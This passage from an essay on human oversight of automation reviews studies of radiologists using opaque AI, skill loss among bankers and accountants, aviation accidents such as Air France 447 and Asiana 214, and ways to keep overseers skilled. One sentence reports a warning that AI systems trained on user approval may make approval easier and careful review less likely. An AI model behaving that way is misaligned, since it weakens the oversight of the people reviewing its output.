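The field study that deals most directly with opacity is *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022). From January 2019, the researchers followed 40 radiologists at a large US teaching hospital for ten months. They observed for more than 500 hours, took notes on over 1,000 cases and did 33 interviews.

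The radiologists worked in three departments, each with its own AI tool. One tool marked possible nodules (small growths that may be cancerous) on lung CT scans. Another marked suspicious areas on mammograms. The third estimated a child's bone age from a hand X-ray, which helps doctors decide whether to treat slow growth with hormones. All three used neural networks, had done well in published tests and gave no reasons for their results. In every department, radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the AI's.

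The tools and the radiologists usually disagreed. The lung and breast tools sometimes failed to mark an area that worried the radiologist, and more often marked one that the radiologist had passed over. The bone-age tool roughly agreed with radiologists in only about a third of cases. These unexplained disagreements made radiologists in all three departments less certain. One breast radiologist complained that a marked patch looked just like the normal tissue elsewhere in the image. Bone-age radiologists, who report in whole years, received answers such as 11 years 8 months and did not know where the extra precision came from. Some began to wonder whether they could read bone ages properly.

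### Checking the scan instead of the software

Only the lung radiologists regularly let the AI's results change their diagnoses. Lebovitz and colleagues attribute this to the radiologists' "AI interrogation practices". The radiologists couldn't question the software, so they re-examined the scan. They zoomed in on the marked spot and scrolled through the neighbouring slices, which can show whether the spot is a nodule or part of a blood vessel. They changed the contrast to judge the spot's density and looked at older scans to see whether it had grown.

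One radiologist checked three marks that the tool had placed where he had seen no nodule, and he accepted two and rejected the third. Another examined two unexpected marks and recognised them as normal bone. Radiologists who rejected a mark after checking it were more confident in their diagnosis than before. When the tool failed to load one afternoon, a radiologist messaged and then phoned a technician, worked on another case while she waited, and reluctantly finished without it.

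The AI remained opaque. The radiologists never learned why it had marked a spot, but they could usually decide for themselves whether the spot was a nodule. The lung tool resembles the box in colonoscopy in this respect. The department's success suggests that experts can make good use of opaque advice if they can check the result.

The checking took extra time, though Lebovitz and colleagues did not measure how much. One lung radiologist thought it worthwhile because he knew his own limitations. In all three departments, even simple cases took longer with AI. Radiologists normally ask a colleague for a second opinion only when they are in real doubt, but the AI gave one on every case.

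### Why two departments ignored the results

The breast radiologists glanced at most of the marks and dismissed them. The bone-age radiologists looked again at the same X-ray and textbook, and rarely changed their minds. Lebovitz and colleagues say that radiologists in these departments either ignored the AI or accepted its results without much thought, but in almost all the cases they describe, the radiologists ignored it.

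They suggest three possible reasons for the difference between departments: how much the AI reduced radiologists' uncertainty, how much time the radiologists had, and how much other material they could use to check a result.

| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of doubt before seeing the AI's result | Whether they had found every nodule | Whether an abnormality was malignant | Little doubt |
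| What the AI gave them | Places to look | Places to look, many of them already dismissed | An age in years and months |
| What they could check it against | Many CT slices with adjustable contrast, and older scans | Eight mammogram images, older mammograms and sometimes ultrasound | One X-ray and a textbook |
| Workload | High | Over 100 patients a day, with less than three minutes for each | Seven or eight bone ages a day among 40 to 50 other diagnoses |
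| Did the AI's results regularly change diagnoses? | Yes | No | No |

The lung tool helped with the part of the job that radiologists found hardest. The breast tool was less useful because those radiologists struggled more to decide what an abnormality meant than to find it, and another unexplained mark didn't help them decide. Neither attitudes to technology nor seniority explains the difference, since all three departments had welcomed AI, and senior and junior radiologists used the tools in similar ways.

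The lung department had the most useful tool, the richest images and less time pressure than the breast department, so the study cannot show which of these mattered most. Giving some breast radiologists twice as long per patient would have tested the effect of time pressure.

Opacity cannot explain why the departments responded differently, because all three tools were about equally opaque. The study also had no comparison with a tool that gave reasons. The bone-age software could have produced maps of the parts of the X-ray that most influenced its estimate, but the hospital had not installed that feature. Lebovitz and colleagues expect explanations to make it easier for professionals to engage with AI, but not necessarily to make them willing to take the time.

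It is also unclear whether ignoring the AI was a mistake. In one case, a radiologist called a patient back to check an area the AI had not marked, and a colleague judged it benign from the new images. The AI may have been right, but the researchers had no long-term health records to confirm it. If most of the AI's marks on mammograms were false alarms, radiologists with three minutes per patient may have had good reason to skip them.

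The radiologists who ignored the AI probably did not lose skill through disuse either, since they still read every image themselves before opening the AI's results. One lung radiologist said she knew of no colleague who looked less closely at a case because of AI. Lebovitz and colleagues argue that using AI without engaging with it amounts to automation, which is true of someone who accepts every result but not of a radiologist who ignores every result and so works alone. They also argue, plausibly, that experts who cannot see an AI's reasoning miss a chance to learn from it, but they did not test what the radiologists had learned.

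### Bankers who did not understand their tools

How an organisation divides work can also make software opaque. *When Knowledge Work and Analytical Technologies Collide* (Anthony, 2021) reports a two-year study of four groups in an investment bank that used software to analyse financial data. In some groups, junior bankers assembled the data and ran the software, and only senior bankers interpreted the results. In others, juniors also interpreted the results, and seniors gave them feedback on their reasoning.

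All the groups had ways of confirming that an analysis was trustworthy. But where juniors and seniors had separate tasks, both took the algorithms in their software for granted without understanding them. Where they shared the interpretation, bankers at both levels were aware of the algorithms and understood how they could affect the results. A plausible reason is that a junior who never has to defend a figure has little reason to ask how the software produced it, and a senior who sees only the finished figure may not know what to ask.

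Some of the bankers did understand their software, so it was probably opaque in practice rather than in principle. The opacity also seems to have resulted from how people worked, whereas the usual worry is that opacity changes how people work.

Junior bankers who did not understand their tools developed less expertise, which affected their careers. This looks like never-skilling. Anthony attributes it to their habit of trusting tools without understanding them, but the division of labour could have caused it directly. Juniors who never interpret an analysis get no practice at interpretation, even if they know how the software works.

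### An accounting firm discovers what it has forgotten

An accounting firm in northern Europe lost a skill even though its software could provide explanations of its results. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes how the firm tracked depreciation, the loss in value of its clients' buildings, machinery and vehicles as they aged. The work was difficult because tax rules and accounting rules treat depreciation differently, and differences that build up over several years are hard to trace to their source.

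In 2008, the firm bought software that took over most of the work. Accountants entered the purchase prices and chose the depreciation methods. The software, which rarely made a mistake, then calculated the figures, produced a report formatted like the tax office's form, and suggested answers to questions that officials might ask.

Seven years later, managers replaced it with a general accounting system because they wanted the whole company on one platform. The new system could not do these calculations. Some months afterwards, clients and tax officials began to ask why the firm's balance sheets contained mismatches. The accountants had left out a step that the old software did automatically, and one of them admitted that they had hardly known it was necessary. The firm had to hire consultants from the software's supplier to correct the reports.

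The software could show the logic behind its calculations, but the accountants rarely opened these explanations. The supplier told users about changes in the law and offered training, though one accountant often stopped listening during it. Another copied the software's suggested answers to the tax office without thinking much about them. The firm made one accountant responsible for keeping the others up to date, but that accountant left soon after the software was removed and took much of the remaining expertise.

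Rinta-Kahila and colleagues think the accounting software's explanations may even have encouraged people to rely on it, because they knew they could look up its reasoning. Users stopped looking at how the software worked, and it eventually became opaque to them. Explanations on request did not protect learning in Shen and Tamkin's programming experiment either.

### How the loss sustained itself

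To explain the decline, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues adapt a model by the management writer Peter Senge, in which a quick fix for a problem makes a lasting solution harder. For example, a person who drinks coffee to stay awake may put off getting more sleep, and then need more coffee. At the accounting firm, the cycle had five steps:

1. The work was laborious, so the accountants relied on the software.
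2. The software worked well, so they became complacent.
3. They stopped following its calculations, keeping up with the tax rules and checking its reports.
4. Their knowledge faded, which made the work harder to do by hand.
5. Harder work gave them more reason to rely on the software.

Managers contributed to a second cycle. Because the software saved time and prevented errors, they saw no need to make training compulsory or test what the accountants knew. The accountants then paid even less attention to the work and relied more on the software. While the software was running, neither they nor their managers had any reason to notice the loss of skill. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggest that outside pressure to maintain professional standards could interrupt this cycle, for example in hospitals.

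To rebuild their skills, the firm's accountants studied tax law and the old software's manual, and used spreadsheets to work out how the software had made its calculations. Managers organised workshops and made outside training compulsory. By mid-2017 the accountants' skills were clearly improving, and as they improved, the work became less of a burden. This suggests the loss was reversible, though recovery took far longer than an overseer would have in an emergency.

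The researchers found the loss of skill by chance, during interviews about automation in general. They described it in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018), and their later account draws on 25 interviews with 16 people, only four of whom had lost skill themselves. Nobody tested the accountants before the software arrived or while they used it, so the details of the cycle depend on what people remembered. The mistakes in the firm's reports are better evidence because they don't depend on memory.

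Even these mistakes do not show how much skill the accountants once had. Two of them joined the department around the time the software arrived and had never learned the harder parts of the job. Some of what the paper calls skill erosion may therefore be skill that was never acquired. The researchers also asked other accountants to assess the model, and those accountants found it relevant to their work. Their assessment shows that the cycle is plausible, but not that each step causes the next.

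### Fear and confidence in surveys

The accountants did not worry about becoming dependent on the software while they were still using it. Lung specialists do worry about becoming dependent on AI, though most of them have hardly begun to use it. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* (Marchi and Corbetta, 2026) reports a May 2026 survey of 118 doctors in ten countries who examine and treat the lungs with cameras and other instruments.

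| Statement about AI in their specialty | Doctors who agreed |
|---|---|
| It has clinical value | 87% |
| Routine use could erode skills that doctors already have | 73% |
| It could prevent trainees from developing skills of their own | 83% |
| Hospitals could become fragile if AI fails or is unavailable | 74% |
| Trainees need sessions without AI | 84% |
| There should be formal rules, such as a minimum number of procedures without AI | 70% |

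More doctors worried about trainees than about existing skills, although most of the research on doctors has measured the skills of people who were already trained. 38% had heard of automation bias, but 81% considered it relevant once the questionnaire had defined it. Marchi and Corbetta take this as a sign that doctors recognise the problem but lack the vocabulary for it. The doctors may instead have agreed because the statement sounded reasonable and they had just read about the danger it describes.

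The response rate was high, at 79% of the 150 doctors invited, but the researchers selected them through professional networks. The survey did not measure skill or ask about opacity. It also cannot test Marchi and Corbetta's argument that their specialty may be especially vulnerable because AI guides the doctor's hands and eyes during a procedure, whereas a radiologist can usually study an image independently.

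A smaller study did compare people's confidence with their performance. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over about six months. The surveys had 21, 36 and 23 participants, and the share who used AI every day rose from 52% in the first to 96% in the last. Participants worked on four mathematical problems, ranging from a simple percentage calculation to an optimization problem with several constraints. Those who used ChatGPT said whether they thought its answer was correct and whether they could prove it.

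Accuracy fell from 95% on the easiest problem to 48% on the hardest. On the hardest, the share of people who thought the answer was correct was almost 35 percentage points higher than the share of correct answers. The share who thought they could prove it was about 14 points lower than the share who believed it, so some people accepted answers that they did not think they could prove.

Hümmer and colleagues conclude that the hard part of solving problems with AI is shifting from finding solutions to checking them. Their results don't show that anyone became less able to check. Accuracy fell because the problems got harder, and the study had no comparison group without AI. People also joined and left between surveys, so changes over time may reflect who took part. With so few participants, one person's answer could shift a result by more than four percentage points. The confidence and accuracy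 figures may also cover different groups, because only ChatGPT users rated their confidence, while the accuracy figures appear to include everyone.

Self-reports like these are good evidence of what people worry about, what they want from training and why they say they ignore a tool, but they are poor evidence of skill. The pilots, for example, overrated their own flying. A survey of the accountants in 2014 would probably have found that they were satisfied and didn't feel they had lost anything.

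Questionnaires and computer logs can also overstate how much people use AI advice. All the radiologists opened the AI's results, so either method could have counted them all as users. The researchers discovered only by watching them that two departments hardly used the results.

### Rejection and deference

When opaque AI advice contradicted radiologists in the breast and bone-age departments, most of them rejected it. Discussions of human oversight usually focus on the opposite problem, people who trust AI too much. Neither a breast radiologist who dismisses the AI's mark after a glance nor an accountant who files a report unread uses the system's result to improve their own judgement.

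People who reject the system's advice at least stay in practice, but they lose its help in catching what they miss. The operators in Bainbridge's account who kept making the decisions themselves presumably stayed in practice this way.

Radiologists sometimes defer to AI advice and sometimes reject it. Those tested by Dratsch and colleagues often followed wrong suggestions about mammograms, whereas the breast radiologists at the hospital dismissed most of the AI's marks. This may be because the hospital's radiologists had to form an opinion before seeing the marks, while those in Dratsch's study saw the AI's suggestion before giving theirs. But the medical students studied by Khanna and colleagues also committed to a diagnosis first, and many still abandoned a correct one.

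People's responses more likely depended on what they had learned to expect. The radiologists in Dratsch's study first saw ten correct suggestions, and the accountants had used reliable software for years, while the breast radiologists had spent years looking at marks they considered useless. This would explain why opaque advice can produce either response. No study has tested this explanation by giving similar professionals the same unexplained advice after different experiences with the system.

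Lebovitz and colleagues observed 40 radiologists in three departments of one hospital. Radiologists in a department share a tool, a type of image, a workload and probably many habits, so the study compares three groups rather than 40 independent cases. That is enough to disprove the idea that opaque advice always makes experts defer, and the lung department alone disproves the idea that experts can never use it well. But three groups cannot show how common each response is in other hospitals, let alone among developers who supervise software agents.

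The hospital was also unusually well resourced, and Lebovitz and colleagues expect less careful use of AI in places with fewer resources or weaker oversight. More accurate tools could change the pattern too. Dell'Acqua's recruiters made less effort when they had a better AI, and breast radiologists who ignore a tool that often raises false alarms might stop checking the results of one that is almost always right.

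## Accident investigations in aviation

An airline crew may have less than a minute to correct an error, while the accounting firm had months. When a crew fails, investigators use the flight recorders to reconstruct what the automation did and how the pilots responded. Their reports are the most detailed evidence of how overseers miss errors, but weaker evidence of why they miss them.

### How documented automation becomes opaque

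Engineers write the rules that an airliner's automation follows, so it is not opaque in the way a neural network is. It can still confuse pilots because it works in modes. A mode sets the automation's target, such as a steady airspeed or a steady rate of climb. Mode confusion occurs when pilots are wrong about which mode is active or what it will do.

The automation sometimes changes mode without a direct command from the pilot. For example, a plane following a planned descent path may switch to holding its speed because it cannot keep to the path. The new mode appears as an abbreviation on a display, where a busy pilot may not notice it. The US aviation regulator (FAA, 1996) studied such problems after a crash at Nagoya, Japan, and other accidents. It found that displays did not make mode changes prominent enough, that there were too many modes, and that aircraft types used different names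 for them.

In the 1990s, the researchers Nadine Sarter and David Woods used the term "automation surprises" for cases where the plane does something its crew did not expect. They argued that surprises are likely when automation can act on its own but gives weak feedback about what it is doing. Pilots then have to work out the automation's state from what they remember of its rules.

In Wood and Rebera's terms, this automation is opaque in practice but not in principle. With most opaque AI advice, the user knows that the reasons are missing, as a radiologist does when given an unexplained score, but a pilot who misunderstands a mode may feel no doubt.

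### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had left two copilots at the controls. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the readings stopped agreeing. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched from "normal law" to "alternate law". In alternate law, the computers no longer prevent a pilot from raising the nose so far that the plane stalls, meaning that the wings lose much of their lift.

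One copilot pulled the nose up, and the plane climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the pilots never mentioned it, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. The captain returned, but none of the three recognised the stall. The plane hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board. France's accident investigation agency, the BEA, explained in *Safety Investigation into the accident on 1 June 2009* (2011) that it could reconstruct these events only after searchers recovered the flight recorders in May 2011.

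AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the agency's conclusions, which begin with the inconsistent airspeeds and the "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path". Investigators thought the crew may not have understood what the switch to alternate law meant. The stall warning may have added to the confusion. Its software treated readings from below 60 knots as invalid, so the warning stopped when the plane became very slow. It came back when the pilot lowered the nose, so the right action seemed to set it off. This is the clearest example of opacity in the accident, but it came after the crew had failed to respond to almost a minute of continuous warning.

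The investigators also pointed out that the copilots had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude or in dealing with unreliable airspeed there. This resembles never-skilling more than deskilling, because the copilots had not been taught these skills in the first place. Flying's *The Final Chapter* links almost all the events that led to the crash to the crew's training and expectations.

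Inattention before the failure explains less of the accident. The copilots noticed at once that the autopilot had disconnected. Their monitoring failed afterwards, when the copilot not flying was slow to notice that the plane had left its flight path and did too little to get his colleague to correct it.

The probes also had a known weakness. AVweb reports that Air France had begun replacing them two days before the crash, and European regulators had earlier decided not to require the change.

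### Asiana 214

The crew of Asiana Airlines flight 214 had working instruments and good weather. On 6 July 2013, their Boeing 777 was approaching San Francisco. The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was new to the 777, and an instructor sat beside him. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes what happened in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014):

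1. The crew managed the descent badly, and five nautical miles from the runway the plane was much too high.
2. To descend faster, the pilot selected a mode called flight level change. The plane was below the altitude he had set in case they had to abandon the landing, so the automation began to climb towards it.
3. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle, which normally adjusts engine power to keep the plane at the right speed, into a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control speed.
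4. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change. At 500 feet the speed was correct, at 137 knots, but it was falling quickly with the engines still at idle.
5. The crew became aware of the problem at about 200 feet but did not try to abandon the landing until they were below 100 feet, which was too late.

The plane struck a seawall and broke apart. Three of the 291 passengers died.

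The crew almost restored automatic speed control by accident. The pilots turned off their flight directors, but the instructor then switched his back on. *Operational Factors*, a set of slides from the NTSB's public meeting, explains that if both had been off at the same time, the autothrottle would have resumed controlling the speed. Boeing's operating and training manuals for the 777 did not mention this.

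The pilot flying wrongly thought that the autothrottle would resume controlling speed after he had moved the levers by hand, and that it would "wake up" if the plane became too slow. According to the trade publisher Informa Markets, the wake-up feature works when the autothrottle is disconnected but not when it is connected and in HOLD, and more experienced 777 pilots called this the "FLCH trap", after the abbreviation for flight level change.

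Two of the investigators told a safety conference that other Asiana pilots had similar gaps in their knowledge. *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015) reports that the pilot flying was in a class that a ground instructor had warned about the exception. Like the accountants whose software offered explanations, the pilot had access to the rule but did not apply it when it mattered.

The investigators also blamed a lack of manual practice. Asiana encouraged its pilots to use as much automation as possible, and they usually left the autopilot on until 1,000 feet. The NTSB concluded that with more manual flying in the 777 during training, the pilot would "most likely" have noticed the falling speed and added power. He had never flown the 777 on a visual approach without radio guidance to the correct descent path, except in a simulator. One investigator, William Bramble, said that the mental skill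 of managing a descent can fade when pilots rely on precise guidance. But nobody had measured this pilot's skill earlier in his career, so it is unclear how much of his difficulty came from lost skill and how much from inexperience with a new aircraft.

The monitoring failure is easier to establish. The instructor did not detect the low speed for about 17 seconds, and the pilot flying did not for at least 24, although the speed was on the displays in front of them. Bramble attributed this mainly to their belief that the autothrottle was controlling it, though they were also tired and busy with the landing checklist.

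Asiana 214 supports the idea that opacity reduces checking better than Air France 447 does. The pilots looked away from their airspeed because they thought they understood the autothrottle, not because they had given up on understanding it. However, they would probably have paid less attention to their speed even if the autothrottle had been controlling it. Their misunderstanding made this normal way of saving effort dangerous. A simulator experiment could test whether opacity reduces checking by thoroughly teaching the HOLD exception to half of a group of pilots, then comparing how often each half looked at the airspeed on the same approach.

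### The 2013 review of accidents and ordinary flights

Two accidents are too few to show how common such problems are. A joint working group of US regulators, airlines, manufacturers, pilots and researchers, including Sarter and Woods, examined many more cases in *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013). The group reviewed official reports on 26 accidents and 20 major incidents worldwide, along with 734 voluntary reports from US pilots and air traffic staff. It also had data from trained observers who sat in the cockpit on 9,155 ordinary flights.

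| Factor | Accidents (26) | Major incidents (20) | Voluntary reports (734) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation behaved in an unexpected or unexplained way | 46% | 60% | 38% |
| Pilots did not understand the automation well enough | 34% | 30% | 5% |
| Pilots were out of the loop | 54% | 50% | 12% |
| Pilots were overconfident in the automation | 27% | 15% | 19% |
| Training was inadequate | 50% | 30% | 16% |

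The factors overlap, so one accident can count in several rows. Surprise was common in all three sets of reports. Poor understanding rarely appears in the voluntary reports, perhaps because people describing their own mistakes are more likely to report what surprised them than to identify a gap in their knowledge.

Pilots chose the wrong mode in 27% of the accidents. On ordinary flights, observers rated how pilots used automation during climb, descent and landing, and the way pilots used modes contributed to more than 40% of the poor or marginal ratings. Some airlines require pilots to call out every mode change, but correct callouts did not fully protect crews from confusion. Crews avoided confusion by anticipating what a mode would do, which takes more knowledge than reading its name off a display. This is good evidence that understanding helps pilots oversee automation, and that making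 them look at the display is not enough.

More than 60% of the accidents involved errors in flying by hand. These errors tended to occur alongside poor understanding of the automation and difficulty taking over from it. Opacity may therefore make a lack of skill more dangerous, because a surprised pilot has to take control at a bad moment. But the overlap does not show that opacity caused the lack of skill. The working group interviewed 11 operators, six manufacturers and a training organisation, and almost all worried about a possible decline in hand-flying. Few could offer direct evidence, because airlines do not usually collect data on it.

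### The limits of accident reports

The working group warned that its percentages do not show how often these problems occur in flight, since it selected events that involved the systems it was studying. The observed flights provide a partial comparison. Investigators identified equipment malfunctions as a factor in 15% of the accidents, but observers recorded malfunctions on 20% of ordinary flights. By contrast, failures to cross-check a colleague's work appeared in almost 60% of the accidents, more than twice the share for ordinary flights. This comparison is rough, because investigators look much harder for mistakes after a crash.

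Hindsight can also make ordinary behaviour look exceptional. The Asiana crew should have abandoned the landing at 500 feet, when the plane was descending too fast with its engines at idle. Yet on the observed flights, crews abandoned only 3% of the approaches that were unstable in this sense and landed safely from the rest, usually within all limits.

Accident reports also leave out most of the cases in which automation prevented a crash. One well-documented exception is US Airways 1549, an Airbus that landed on the Hudson River in 2009 after birds disabled both engines. The working group notes that the plane's protection against raising the nose too far helped the crew. Air France 447 lost similar protection when its controls switched to alternate law. Boeing made a broader version of this point after the Asiana investigation, objecting that the 777's type of automation had accumulated over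 200 million flight hours and 55 million safe landings, according to Aviation Week's *Asiana Flight 214*. That record shows the system is usually safe, but not that pilots understand it, since most flights never expose a misunderstanding.

Investigators also cannot rerun an accident with a better-practised crew, so the NTSB's "most likely" is an expert judgement. Simulator tests by Casner and colleagues give some reason to doubt that practice would be enough, because pilots who had practised with puzzling instruments did no better than the rest.

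Larger collections of accidents have the same weakness. In *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, Leonidov (2025) identified 73 events from 2010 to 2024 in which airline crews lost control in flight. In 41 of them, reports cited poor manual flying, late recognition of the plane's condition or improper control inputs. Leonidov takes this as strong support for more manual practice, but acknowledges that the effect of skill loss on accident rates is hard to isolate. The three factors may also have causes other than lost skill. For example, a distracted pilot may recognise a problem late.

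Meanwhile, flying has become much safer. A joint industry and government team set up in 1998 aimed to cut the fatality rate of US commercial aviation by 80% by 2007, and reported a cut of 83%. In 2013 the working group described the accident rate as the lowest ever, and attributed this partly to automation, along with better training, procedures and safety data.

Falling accident rates do not rule out a loss of skill, however. For accidents that happen because a crew fails to take over successfully,

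accidents per million flights = takeovers needed per million flights × share of takeovers that fail

Suppose, with invented numbers, that better automation cuts emergency takeovers from ten per million flights to one, while loss of skill raises the share of takeovers that fail from 10% to 40%. Accidents would fall from 1 to 0.4 per million flights, even though crews would be four times as likely to fail in a takeover.

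To find out whether this is happening, researchers would have to count the takeovers that went well. The working group found very few sources of data on pilots' successes. Airlines could use routine flight recordings to identify unexpected autopilot disconnections and track how well crews handled them from year to year. Airlines could also ask each crew soon afterwards whether it had understood why the autopilot disconnected, then compare recoveries with and without that understanding.

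## Ways to keep overseers skilled and attentive

For decades, US regulators have required pilots and reactor operators to stay in practice, without waiting for data on successful takeovers. Researchers and employers have since developed other measures, such as planting errors for overseers to catch and making their jobs more varied. Few of these measures have been tested for longer than a single session, and most would work the same way whether or not the system gave reasons for its advice.

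### Minimum amounts of practice

US airlines may not assign a pilot to a type of aircraft unless the pilot has made at least three takeoffs and landings in that type in the past 90 days, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualification* rule. The pilot can make them in an approved simulator. A pilot who falls short must make three more under supervision, including a takeoff with a simulated failure of the most critical engine.

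The rule sets a low minimum. The long-haul pilots in *Flying the Needles* landed at least twice as often as it requires, yet they flew less precisely than short-haul pilots. The rule also doesn't include a general requirement to switch off the automation, and it doesn't cover navigation or diagnosing faulty instruments, where Casner and colleagues found pilots weakest.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Licenses* section sets stricter rules for reactor operators. An operator at a US nuclear power plant must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. One who works fewer must complete 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before returning to normal duty. Operators also take an operating test every year. They must practise responding to a loss of coolant or electrical power every year, and to rarer problems such as a failed nuclear instrument every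 two years. They can practise on a simulator.

Time on shift at a smoothly running plant gives little practice at emergencies, so the simulated faults probably build more skill than the minimum number of shifts. Operators must also show that they understand the mechanisms they control. In practice, this requirement addresses opacity, which the pilots' rule does not. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) announced in *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) that it was revising its rules on operators' licences.

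No trial has tested either set of rules by comparing people who had to meet the minimum with people who did not. The best evidence for the rules is indirect, from studies such as Ebbatson's, in which pilots with more recent practice flew more steadily.

### Encouraging practice without measuring it

Airlines can meet the minimum and still leave pilots with little hand-flying. In January 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sent airlines a safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations*, after an analysis of flight data found an increase in manual handling errors. The alert recommended, but did not require, that airlines let pilots fly by hand when the workload was low and include more manual flying in training.

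Three years later, *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit by the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, found that the FAA did not know whether pilots were flying by hand any more often. The auditors visited nine randomly selected airlines, and only two had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. Senior FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but no industry-wide data supported the figure.

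Two of the nine airlines discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One restricted it to "low-threat" environments, a policy that sounds similar to the FAA's advice, but its managers admitted that their pilots rarely if ever flew in them. Training did not clearly make up for this lack of practice. None of the airlines' initial simulator programmes specified how long pilots had to fly by hand. One pilot who examined others for the FAA told the auditors that most pilots switched on the autopilot as soon as they could during tests, to avoid mistakes.

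The FAA agreed to develop standards for practice in manual flying, and pointed to a 2013 rule that would require airlines to train pilots in manually flown arrivals and departures by 2019. It refused to develop metrics for how well pilots monitor the automation. Its later guidance, *Flightpath Management* (2022), recommends that airlines identify opportunities for manual flying on ordinary flights, but it is not binding. In Europe, according to the regulator EASA, some airlines require full automation except at takeoff and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever possible.

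An employer that wants overseers to practise without AI therefore needs to record how often they do. Most AI software could log this automatically.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Practice keeps up overseers' skill but doesn't make them think about the case in front of them. One way to make them think is to have them commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in an experiment with 199 people, reported in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They also tested two other "cognitive forcing functions", features that make it harder to accept advice without thinking. One made people wait for the advice, and the other showed it only if they asked.

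People with these features followed wrong advice less often than people who received advice with only an explanation or a confidence level. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, which could be a serious obstacle to using those designs in commercial software. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn that developers who train AI systems on users' approval may end up with systems that make approval easier and careful review less likely.

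Later results on answering first are less encouraging. In the exercise experiment by Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, people who answered first followed wrong suggestions about as often as those who saw an explanation straight away. Answering first did not help people learn in the nutrition experiments, and many of the medical students in Khanna's study answered first and still gave up a correct diagnosis.

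Deciding before seeing the AI's advice may do more to maintain people's skill than to help them resist bad advice, because they still do the whole task every time. It also leaves a record of first answers, which an employer could compare with the correct ones to track unaided performance on every case without a separate test. However, people who know that help is coming may put less effort into their first answer. The main drawback is the extra time. A doctor who reads every scan alone and then compares that reading with the software's takes longer than one who works without the software.

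### Planted errors

Airport security staff have to stay alert even though almost every bag is harmless. Screening software can insert images of guns, knives or bombs into X-rays of real luggage, then show the screener whether she caught them. Mitchell and colleagues propose similarly planting known errors in the output of AI systems. If an overseer missed one, the employer could offer a break, a different task or retraining.

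The earlier calculation of when checking pays shows why this might work. A reviewer stopped checking a transparent system that was wrong in 0.5% of cases, because a check that caught 80% of errors was worth only 0.4 and cost 1. Suppose her employer plants errors in another 1% of cases, and missing one costs her as much as missing a real error. A check is now worth

(0.005 + 0.01) × 0.8 × 100 = 1.2

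so she starts checking again. The method can also make it worthwhile to check an opaque system. When the real error rate is 2% and a check catches only 30% of errors, the employer has to plant errors in more than about 1.3% of cases. But the reviewer would still miss 70% of them, and penalties for errors she had little chance of seeing might well discourage her.

An experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh offers some indirect support for planting errors. People caught more of an automated monitor's failures when its reliability varied, and planted errors would similarly stop a system from seeming dependable.

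Planted errors have to resemble real ones. A screener may learn to recognise inserted guns without getting better at finding real ones, and real guns are too rare to show whether she has improved. Gan and Gan add that planted errors test only whether overseers catch the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. An employer must also remove each planted error before it does harm, which is easy with a document under review but much harder during a live medical procedure.

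Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that the results could also end up in performance reviews. Overseers might then concentrate on spotting the planted items, and the number they caught would no longer measure how well they were checking.

### Simulators and rotation

Simulators let overseers practise handling very rare failures without putting real people at risk. In a 2011 review cited by Gan and Gan, William McGaghie and colleagues found that simulation with deliberate practice taught specific medical skills better than traditional clinical training.

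However, people may get better at the exercise without learning the skill it is meant to teach. The auditors describe a 2013 NASA study in which pilots faced abnormal events, some presented in the predictable way typical of airline training and others less predictably. Their practice did not necessarily carry over to the less predictable events. This could explain why Casner and colleagues found that refresher training with puzzling instruments made no difference. Simulated AI failures should therefore come without warning and vary between sessions.

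Mitchell and colleagues propose rotating people between work with and without AI to prevent both fatigue and loss of skill. Two of the colonoscopy studies amount to informal tests of this proposal. Doctors in both Japan and Poland alternated between working with and without the software, but unaided detection fell only in Poland. Rotation may therefore not be enough by itself, though the fall in Poland could have had other causes. Neither study compared rotation with constant use of the software, the comparison an employer would need.

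### Accountability and better-designed jobs

People may check more carefully if they have to answer for the result. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported in 2000 that people showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people followed fewer wrong suggestions when correct answers earned more money. By contrast, a 2010 review that Gan and Gan cite found that training and instructions did not prevent automation bias.

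Holding overseers accountable helps only if they have the time and ability to check the AI's output. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend removing targets that reward volume and choosing overseers who do not benefit when the output is approved.

Employers need to be accountable too. In Gan and Gan's model, an organisation that bears the full cost of missed errors keeps its staff skilled enough to detect 50% of errors when an intermediate checker first fails. One that bears only 30% of the cost lets its staff's skill decline until they detect 23%. Making individual reviewers accountable would not correct this, because the employer decides how much practice to pay for.

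One approach is to design the job so that overseers want to check the AI's work. In the grading workshops run by Faas and colleagues, some of the 12 participants said that overseeing the AI made them feel useless, lazy, bored or tired. One had a better experience after deciding to look for students whom the AI had wrongly failed, because this gave the work a purpose.

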